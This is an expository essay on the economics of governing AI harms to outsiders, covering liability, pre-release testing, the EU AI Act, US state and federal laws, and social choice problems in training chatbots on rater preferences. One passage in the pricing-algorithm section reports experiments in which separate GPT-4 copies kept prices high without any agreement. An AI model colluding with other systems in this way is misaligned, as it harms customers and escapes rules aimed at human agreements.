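Losses from competition are mostly pecuniary externalities, so it is often sensible to deny compensation for them. Denying it for many other financial losses is harder to justify. If an AI agent shuts down a port's computers, a shop that receives no deliveries may have no claim, even though nobody gains the sales it loses. Ramakrishnan would expand negligence to cover some economic and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing.

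### A reason not to look for danger

Liability can also discourage companies from studying their own systems. A developer that tests a model and finds a danger creates evidence that a future victim could use in court. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies on these companies to discover what their models can do.

Under Europe's disclosure rule, a court can make a company hand over its test results, and even compile them into new documents, but it cannot obtain the results of a test that the company never ran. The directive also lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. For an ordinary product, a company gains nothing by ignoring what other experts know. But the developer of a new AI model may be the only one able to find the defect, so it may preserve this defence by not looking for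 it.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability also needs rules that let officials or neutral experts check whether developers are investigating the risks. In an earlier article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, he described liability as a "gap-filler" until such rules exist. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be central because it deals directly with the harm companies impose on others. Yet his insurance requirement depends on the same information, since the required coverage would increase with the dangerous capabilities found in testing.

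## When are direct rules better than prices, and what do current rules cover?

Direct rules apply before anyone is hurt. A government can order developers to look for dangers they would rather not find, forbid a use of AI, or require official approval before a system is released. A charge usually works better for electricity or noise, because officials can measure the harm and correct the rate later. A rule works better when the harm is irreversible, when nobody knows how large it will be, or when it could exceed what the firm can pay.

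Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits of $100 million but has a 20% chance of doing $600 million of permanent harm. Releasing it immediately would cost society a net $20 million on average. A one-year test would show whether the system is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefits by $10 million. Testing the system first and releasing it only if it is safe would gain society $72 million on average.

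A developer that received the whole benefit and paid for all the harm would choose the test too. But if a court could collect at most $50 million from it, the developer would expect to make $90 million by releasing the system immediately, so it would skip the test. A tax of $120 million, equal to the expected harm, would stop the immediate release, but the government would have to know the odds and the damage to set it. The government could require a test knowing only that the harm might be serious and permanent.

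### Testing and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how far its system departs from existing ones. A more novel system is more useful, but it costs more to develop and its effects on outsiders are less certain. The developer can sell it to everyone immediately, or try it on a small group before deciding whether to sell it more widely.

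Let v be what the system is worth to one user, minus any expected harm to that user. Let e be the expected harm, per head, that one person's use does to everyone else. The developer suffers this harm too but ignores what others suffer, so it releases the system untested if v is at least e. With N households, society would want immediate release only if v is at least (N + 1)e.

If there are 99 households and v is $100, society wants a test whenever e is above $1, while the developer wants one only when e is above $100. Both would test a very risky system and release a nearly harmless one, but they disagree when e is between $1 and $100. A law that bans only the most dangerous systems therefore misses most of the problem.

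Testing can also justify more ambitious inventions. In one numerical example, the developer chooses a novelty level of 0.6 and releases the system immediately. If society had to release everything untested, its best choice would be 0.16. With testing, its best choice would be 10.7, because it could try a very novel system and withdraw it if it proved harmful.

The table compares the remedies in the model.

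| Policy | Are testing and release decisions right? | Does the developer build the right system? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Yes, if everyone agrees on the odds | Yes, on the same condition | No firm can pay for unlimited harm |
| Capped liability | No | No | The developer ignores harm above the cap |
| Tax on expected harm before release | Yes, if everyone agrees on the odds | Yes, on the same condition | Firms pay for harm that may never happen |
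| Approval of only the ideal design | Yes | Yes | The regulator would not keep its word |
| Required tests and case-by-case approval | Yes | Often too novel | The regulator needs expertise |

Guerreiro and colleagues consider the taxes unworkable because developers and regulators disagree about the risks, but that seems too strong for the release decision. In the model's formulas, if the regulator taxes the harm it expects all the households to suffer, an optimistic developer misjudges only its own share of the harm, one part in N + 1. Optimism does more damage earlier, when the developer decides what to build, because an optimistic developer expects the test to go well. It also weakens liability, since an optimist doesn't expect to be sued.

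Approving only the ideal design would be enough if developers believed the regulator would reject every other design. But once a developer has spent the money on a different design, rejecting it would deprive society of a system that may still do more good than harm. Developers can foresee that the regulator will therefore approve it.

Required tests with case-by-case approval therefore come closest to the social optimum among the policies that Guerreiro and colleagues think a government could carry out. But a developer can still choose a design that is worse for society. Suppose a modest design would be worth $60 million after testing and do $10 million of harm to outsiders, while a bold one would be worth $80 million and do $50 million of harm. The modest design has the larger net benefit, $50 million instead of $30 million, but the regulator would approve either, so the developer builds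 the bold one. Liability for the harm that remains after approval can correct this by making the modest design more profitable, provided the harm is small enough for the firm to pay.

The weakest assumption is that a trial on a tiny group can reveal how a system affects everybody. A trial might show that a model helps people write malware, but it wouldn't show what happens when every driver follows the same navigation advice or when competing shops all let language models set their prices.

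### Why slower adoption can be best

A government may also learn about a danger by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors that adopted it will be unable to go back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

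A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the paper's illustration these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so a sector that adopts immediately has a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck. Each year without a disaster lowers μ.

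The illustration assumes that a disaster would cause damage equal to one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the new one starts at the same quality. The table shows the best share of sectors to switch to the new technology, calculated from the model's formula for two of its possible growth rates.

| Years without a disaster | Estimated chance of danger | Best share if it improves 2.6% a year | Best share if it improves 3.8% a year |
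|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first decades, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Its misuse does more damage because it is more capable, and its greatest benefits are so far in the future that a delay now sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

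Firms adopt AI too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose that in a disaster, social media companies would lose the equivalent of their output, but society would lose five times as much because AI-written disinformation had corrupted elections. A disaster at drug laboratories would do damage worth three times their output, all of it borne by the laboratories. Society should let the laboratories adopt first, but the social media companies will adopt sooner because they would lose less themselves. A uniform tax would delay both without changing the order.

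The correct tax differs by sector. As a share of the sector's output, it is

μλη × (damage to society − damage to the firm) ÷ (ρ − g)

where both kinds of damage are multiples of output, ρ is the discount rate (4% here) and g is the growth rate of the new technology. At 2.6% growth, the social media companies would owe 143% of their output at the start, which amounts to a ban. After 40 years without a disaster they would owe 23%. A government that cannot calculate such taxes can use what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. It lets low-risk sectors choose freely and forbids the technology in high-risk ones until a set date. They prove that some such policy always improves on no regulation in their model, although the government still has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

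The 40 to 60 years are not a forecast, since nobody knows the true values. The case for waiting also depends on people learning about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) argues that if people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption may be best, especially where they can reverse it. A scheduling program that a hospital can switch off is a good candidate for learning by use, unlike a model whose weights anyone can download and keep.

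### The EU AI Act

Some existing rules protect customers, others protect outsiders, and the European Union's AI Act does some of both. Its rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, which has applied since August 2, 2026, protects users. The Act's strictest requirements concern "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help run critical infrastructure. A rejected applicant is usually an outsider, because the employer chose and paid for the software.

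Those requirements are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by its deadline will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to launch early. Even without such changes, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

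The same regulation added a ban that protects outsiders directly. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Operators may not use any system to make such material. Making a "nudification" app more reliable would only increase the harm to the person in the picture, because the harm comes from the app doing what its customer wants.

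The Act also covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026. But the Act is about health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not protect households from higher power bills or address Wikipedia's loss of readers.

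### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies most fully to developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to BillTrack50. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

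New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while California's law caps them at $1 million per violation. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies.

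Both laws protect outsiders, but only from disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Pollution from the Southaven turbines would not qualify, even at the highest estimate of 18 deaths a year. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most other state AI laws deal with bias or consumer deception. Those laws therefore protect customers and the people a system makes decisions about.

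The federal government has tried for more than a year to override state AI laws, but has not passed a statute. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt, in a defence bill, also failed (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

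In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not penalise developers when third parties break the law with their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This matters particularly to outsiders, because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never identify the attacker, and the developer may be the only party with both the money and the ability to prevent the next attack. The White House would still let states enforce general laws against fraud and local governments decide where data centres go.

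The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would set national rules on catastrophic risk and bar states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws.

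*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned that state laws can conflict, as when they require websites to verify ages but restrict the data needed to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep control of fraud and children's safety and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division fits the economics of externalities, because a state legislature can deal with harm within its borders but has little reason to count harm in other states, as the Southaven turbines show.

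### Rules on pricing algorithms

Competition law protects rivals' customers as well as a seller's own. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 included no fine, but it bars RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old.

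In 2025, New York banned landlords from coordinating rents through software that pools several owners' data. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids companies in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from pressuring others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. Another New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but this disclosure does not help a rival's customers.

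These rules mainly target shared data, agreements and pressure. In the experiments with GPT-4, separate copies of the model kept prices high without any agreement between the firms, and rules about agreements would probably not cover that. A regulator could require tests of pricing software before firms use it, but a program's effect on prices depends on which other programs it competes with, so it could pass the test and still raise prices later.

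### Operators or developers

In a report of September 14, 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing British law applies to AI mainly when someone deploys it, and places little responsibility on the developers who design it. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that poses unacceptable risks, according to Mondaq. The committee proposed an independent body with both powers, and high-risk uses would need that body's approval in advance. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. The data-protection regulator told the committee that it did not consider AI's privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation".

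It makes sense to regulate operators when the harm depends on how they use a system, as with a charging lot next to bedrooms. Operators are a poor target when the fault lies in the model, because a small employer, for example, cannot inspect the hiring software it buys. California's frontier law instead regulates the developer and leaves ordinary uses to other laws.

| Rule | In force on December 5, 2026? | Who must comply | Outsiders it protects |
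|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on non-consensual sexual images | Yes | Developers and operators | The people depicted |
| EU high-risk requirements | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers and operators | Job applicants, borrowers and others |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers | Potential victims of a catastrophe |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Potential victims of a catastrophe |
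| California law on shared pricing algorithms | Yes | Sellers and software suppliers | Rivals' customers |
| FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill | Frontier developers | Potential victims of a catastrophe |
| British approval system | No, only a recommendation | Developers and operators | People whose rights AI could harm |

### Licensed private regulators

Testing and approval require skills that most governments lack. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private companies to do much of the work. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private regulators would develop ways to meet it and apply for licences. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government would check the results and revoke the licences of regulators that missed the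 target. Competition would encourage regulators to find cheaper and better methods.

Private regulators might compete for business by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Suppose leniency would bring a private regulator $2 million a year in extra business, and its licence is worth $50 million. The threat of losing the licence deters leniency only if the yearly chance of losing it is above 4%. The government therefore needs people who know enough to catch bad work.

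The FRONTIER Act would create a limited version of this system. Its licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, but only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one (amuse, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). Other large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own plans. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the government review the most advanced models itself.

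### Capture, delay and protection for incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. AI companies have the money to lobby and most of the relevant knowledge, and amuse cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act. This is weak evidence of capture, because a company can favour a good rule. A regulator may also have honest reasons to listen to established firms. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by Callander and Li in which incumbents and the regulator both benefit from the status quo, so both want only innovations that improve on it. New entrants in the model have nothing to lose and press for approval whenever it would profit them, so more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information.

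Incumbents can still gain from the cost of compliance. A $5 million audit takes 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.1% from one that earns $5 billion. Delay can be worse for a small company. amuse compares the verifier system to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would spend $45 million while it waited. The bill's sponsors reply that its duties increase with a developer's size, and amuse acknowledges that the bill also orders a yearly government study of whether there are enough verifiers. But thresholds based on revenue and spending let a small developer avoid the strictest checks even if its model is as dangerous as a large developer's.

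Rule-making is slow in both Europe and the United States. Europe has postponed its main requirements because it lacks standards. In Washington, Obernolte and Trahan had to split a 269-page draft into 11 bills for different committees, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. California moved faster. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, but it mostly requires companies to publish and follow plans they write themselves. Laws that fix the goal and let regulators or licensed verifiers update the tests should stay useful longer than laws that prescribe the tests. The drawback is that companies are less certain what they will have to do, which can discourage invention. Gans cites research finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

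The shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve through better drafting. Of 81 large AI models in a 2024 count that Guerreiro and colleagues cite, industry alone had built 71 and governments two. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year, ten times the center's maximum funding for 2026. Without such spending, a government that required approval would have to rely largely on the developers' own evidence.

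## How can conflicting preferences be combined into one decision about AI?

Even an expert regulator needs to know what the public wants, and the public may have no consistent preference. Suppose a city can allow robotaxis to charge overnight beside people's homes, put a fee on the practice or ban it, and three groups of equal size disagree about which to choose.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
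|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Allow | Fee | Ban |
| Residents who want some limit | Fee | Ban | Allow |
| Residents who think nobody should sell permission to disturb people | Ban | Allow | Fee |

Two-thirds of the city would rather allow the charging than put a fee on it, two-thirds prefer a fee to a ban, and two-thirds prefer a ban to allowing it. Whatever the council chooses, a majority would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785. A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda, because if the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins.

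If every ranking is equally likely, a large electorate has a cycle among three options about 9% of the time, and the risk grows with the number of options. Real opinions usually have more structure. Many people would judge these policies by how strict they are, so someone who wanted a ban would accept a fee as second best. If the residents who object to selling permission ranked the fee second, it would beat both alternatives and the cycle would disappear.

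### Two impossibility theorems

A social choice rule is a formula that turns many people's preferences into one group choice or ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can consistently rank three or more options and also meet four conditions. As Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, explains them, they are:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
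- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions, but it produces no ranking when the majorities form a cycle. Most other voting rules break the last condition, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives and whose main purpose is to prevent spoilers. In an example that Maskin bases on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters put Trump first, 35% Kasich and 25% Rubio. If only first choices count, Trump wins because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich, whom 60% of the voters prefer to Trump.

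Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in the 1970s. If at least three options can win, voters may have any preferences, and the rule does not use chance, then either one person always gets their way or somebody can sometimes do better by lying. In the city example, suppose the council first puts a fee against allowing the charging, then puts the winner against a ban. If everyone votes honestly, the ban, which is the passengers' last choice, wins. If the passengers pretend to prefer the fee in the first round, the fee wins both rounds. The theorem does not show that such opportunities are common or easy to spot.

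### Acting on what people do agree on

Korinek and Balwit respond to Arrow's theorem by giving up on a complete ranking. People who disagree about whether B is better than C may still agree that A is better than either. In their account, an AI system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the comparisons on which society generally agrees. They would accept near-universal agreement, since a few dissenters should not block, for example, a rule against discrimination. Human rights similarly settle some questions and leave the rest open.

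The level of agreement needed to rule out cycles rises with the number of options. In a cycle among three options, each voter can agree with at most two of the three comparisons, so average support for the comparisons is at most two-thirds. A system that acts only on comparisons with more than two-thirds support therefore avoids such cycles. With ten options, the threshold is 90%.

No comparison in the city case passes this test. This is probably typical of externalities, because the operator gains from the activity that harms outsiders. A partial ranking can rule out conduct that almost everyone condemns, but it will seldom settle how many cars may charge at night. If change requires broad agreement, whatever the law already permits continues by default, which often favours the operator. Korinek and Balwit accept that governments have to resolve many of these conflicts in some other way.

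### Training a chatbot already involves a vote

AI developers combine conflicting preferences whenever they train a chatbot on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

chance that a rater prefers answer x to answer y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

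The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The formula treats disagreement among raters as noise around one shared opinion. If raters want different things, the scores determine the outcome even though no one chose a voting rule.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that the hidden rule is close to the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, which ranks the options by the share of comparisons each wins. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the predicted share of wins for each answer equals the actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores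 rank the answers by how often they win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a neighbour. Answer A reports everything publicly available, B gives only the neighbour's job and workplace, and C is a refusal. Sixty percent of raters rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

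| Answer | Points from each of the 60% | Points from each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: report everything | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B: job and workplace only | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C: refuse | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer leaves out the refusal, A wins by 60% to 40%. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, so the method breaks Arrow's independence condition.

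The result also depends on how often each answer appears. The formula in the proof implies that B wins if refusals make up more than a fifth of the answers that raters compare, and A wins if they make up less. Language models easily produce many versions of the same answer, so twenty reworded refusals could change how the chatbot treats the neighbour. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as duplicates.

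Even a routine step in preparing the data can change the winner. Many developers record only which answer most raters preferred in each comparison, not the size of the majority. Doing so in this example would give A the highest score, because A beats both of the others.

### A fault, or a way of counting strength of feeling?

Maskin thinks Arrow's independence condition is too strict, because it prevents a rule from reflecting how strongly people feel. The 40% place a refusal between B and A, which suggests they see a large gap between those answers. The 60% place A directly above B, which suggests a smaller gap. If each step down a person's ranking makes them worse off by the same amount, B is better on average, and the Borda count is right to choose it.

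Maskin would let the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks them and how many other options each person places between them. This condition still prevents the Rubio problem. The Borda count is the only voting rule that meets it along with several conditions that almost every familiar rule meets, such as treating all voters alike.

But a ranking is weak evidence of how strongly people feel. Suppose A is worth 1 to each of the 60% and B is worth 0.1, while the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. The rankings are the same as before, but A is now worth 0.92 on average and B 0.46. Any inference from rankings to strength of feeling also depends on which options the developer included.

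*Optimal Voting* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which the Borda count does well on average. One result is that it maximises total welfare in large electorates if each voter's values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. Externalities often violate that assumption. A few people near the charging lots may lose a great deal while thousands of passengers gain a little, and the ballots of those few look just like the ballots of people who mildly dislike noise.

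### How much welfare can this training lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit users could have received to the average benefit they get from the trained model. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to a user. A user who values one answer d more than another chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^−βd), where a larger β means choices follow values more reliably. At β = 5, a user picks the better answer 99% of the time when the difference is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.1.

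Such data can fail to show that a small group has a lot at stake. Suppose one special answer has a value of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for everyone else. Each of the many other answers has a value of 0.1 for the remaining 80% and 0 for the 20%. The special answer wins 99% of its comparisons in the small group and 38% in the large one, or about 50% overall. The other answers also split evenly against one another. The win rates therefore don't show which answer is special, even though its average value is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08.

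If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Without a penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour, standard training does somewhat worse than this, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the formula, about 6.4. When the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen if raters mostly compare two answers with a popular one that the chatbot almost never gives. The scores then say a lot about the popular answer and little about which of the other two is better, but those two are the only ones the chatbot can realistically choose between.

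Another method, Nash learning, reaches the best possible guarantee in every case. It trains the chatbot so that raters would choose its answers over any other version's at least half the time. If the raters' preferences form a cycle, the chatbot picks among several answers at random. In the city's cycle, the corresponding rule would choose each policy with probability one-third. A chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times can do this more easily than a council can choose laws by lottery.

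Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that standard training is a "decent utilitarian aligner". They found that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the chatbot gave before this training. In a representative case, with a limit on extreme scores, distortion is roughly proportional to β × B, where B is the natural logarithm of the largest mismatch. If no answer is more than ten times as common in one set as in the other, B is at most about 2.3. When the sets match, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

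Nika Haghtalab worked on both papers, and the later one narrows the earlier warning. Developers can avoid the worst losses by having raters compare answers that the chatbot itself produces. The loss in the small-group example would remain, because it comes from asking each person only one question. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the groups and what each one wants.

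### Enforcing unanimity and limits on harm

Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward model may not prefer one answer to another even when every rater does. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it gives weights to their features and cannot choose each score separately.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a reward model can rank answers incorrectly even when it learns from a single rater. Suppose the features are detail and caution, and the rater cares twice as much about caution. One answer is far more detailed than the other two. Those two are nearly identical, but the rater prefers the one that is slightly more cautious and slightly less detailed. Two of the three comparisons therefore involve a big difference in detail. If the total weight is limited, the reward model puts almost all of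 it on detail and ranks the two similar answers the wrong way round. With several raters, disagreement has much the same effect as a limit on the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. One answer can then score higher than another despite being worse on every principle. They prove that somewhat more complex reward models can fail in the same way. The problem disappears for simple models if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the differences between answers are equally large. Real data will not meet these conditions, but the result suggests developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully. Even when the conditions hold, the reward model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

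Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from what a system does to each person it affects. If each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the system's effects, a developer can maximise total welfare while limiting how much anyone can lose. Suppose one version of a system gives nine people 10 points of welfare each and takes 30 from a tenth, for a total of 60. A second version gives the nine people 5 each and takes 5 from the tenth, for a total of 40. If nobody may lose more than 10, the best choice is a blend that behaves like the first version 20% of the time and the second version 80% of the time. The nine then gain 6 each and the tenth loses 10, for a total of 44, which is 16 less than the total without the limit.

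### Raters who exaggerate

All these methods work better if people report their preferences honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody else cares about. Methods that make honesty everyone's best choice may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare with k raters, or 1% with a hundred raters. The proof uses a version of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that allows for chance.

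One way around the theorem is to hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each decision, since lying cannot help a voter when there are only two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this works in their model. But a yes-or-no vote again ignores how much each person has at stake, so the passengers could outvote the neighbours every time.

### A bidding rule that rewards honesty

If people can pay money, a decision rule can account for how strongly they feel and still reward honesty. Edward Clarke discovered such a rule, and Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock developed it in the 1970s. Everyone states what a proposal is worth to them, and it passes if the total is positive. Anyone whose statement changes the result pays the net cost of that change to everyone else.

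Suppose a restriction on night charging would cost an operator $60 and benefit two residents, Rosa by $40 and Sam by $30. The net benefit is $10, so the restriction passes.

| Person | Value of the restriction | Total for the other two | Result without this person | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | $40 | −$30 | Fails | $30 |
| Sam | $30 | −$20 | Fails | $20 |
| Operator | −$60 | $70 | Passes | $0 |

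Rosa gains nothing by lying. Her $30 payment depends only on what Sam and the operator claim, so claiming $35 or $100 would not change it. If she claimed less than $30, the restriction would fail and she would lose her net gain of $10. The operator could block the restriction by claiming a loss of $80, but because its claim would then change the result, it would have to pay $70 to avoid a loss of $60. That $70 is the benefit the residents would lose, so the payment works like a Pigouvian tax on the operator's vote.

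Rothkopf (2007) argues in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* that the rule's elegance hides serious practical problems. One is what to do with the payments. Rosa and Sam pay a total of $50, which has to go to somebody outside the decision, even though it would seem fair to give it to the operator, who has lost $60. If the operator expected to receive the money, it could claim a loss of $69. The restriction would still pass, and the residents' payments would rise to $68. Payments are usually small in large groups because one person rarely changes the result, but here they are five times the net gain from the restriction.

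Collusion is a more serious problem. If Rosa and Sam each claim $100, the restriction would pass even if either claim were removed, so neither pays anything. They could do the same even if the restriction were worth only $1 to each of them and cost the operator $60. An operator that registered two subsidiaries as separate participants could likewise block any restriction without paying.

The rule also measures benefits by what people can pay. As with the earlier tenant who could spare only $5 for quiet, a poor resident's lost sleep counts for less than a rich one's. In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, the Oxford economist Fryxell objects that people may have to pay even when nothing gets built. An experiment, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, found that asking for voluntary contributions to a project worked better when participants knew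 one another's payoffs.

Some businesses do use the rule. Facebook, for example, has sold advertising with a version of it. Selling advertising avoids two of these problems because the seller keeps the payments and advertisers already think in terms of money.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is a simpler way to count strength of feeling. Each person can buy any number of votes, n, for n² dollars. Each extra vote costs $2 more than the last, so someone with twice as much at stake will buy about twice as many. Suppose everyone buys one vote for every $10 at stake. The operator buys six votes for $36, Rosa buys four for $16 and Sam buys three for $9, so the restriction passes by seven votes to six. If Rosa and Sam had only $20 and $10 at stake, it would fail by three votes to six, although an ordinary vote would pass it by two to one.

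Quadratic voting does not require people to state what the restriction is worth to them, and the organiser can share out the money afterwards. But honest voting is only approximately the best strategy. People buy votes in proportion to their stakes only if they all expect a vote to have the same small effect on the result, which is more plausible in a city than among three people. Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to collusion and false identities, because six votes cost one person $36, but six people who buy one each pay $6 in total.

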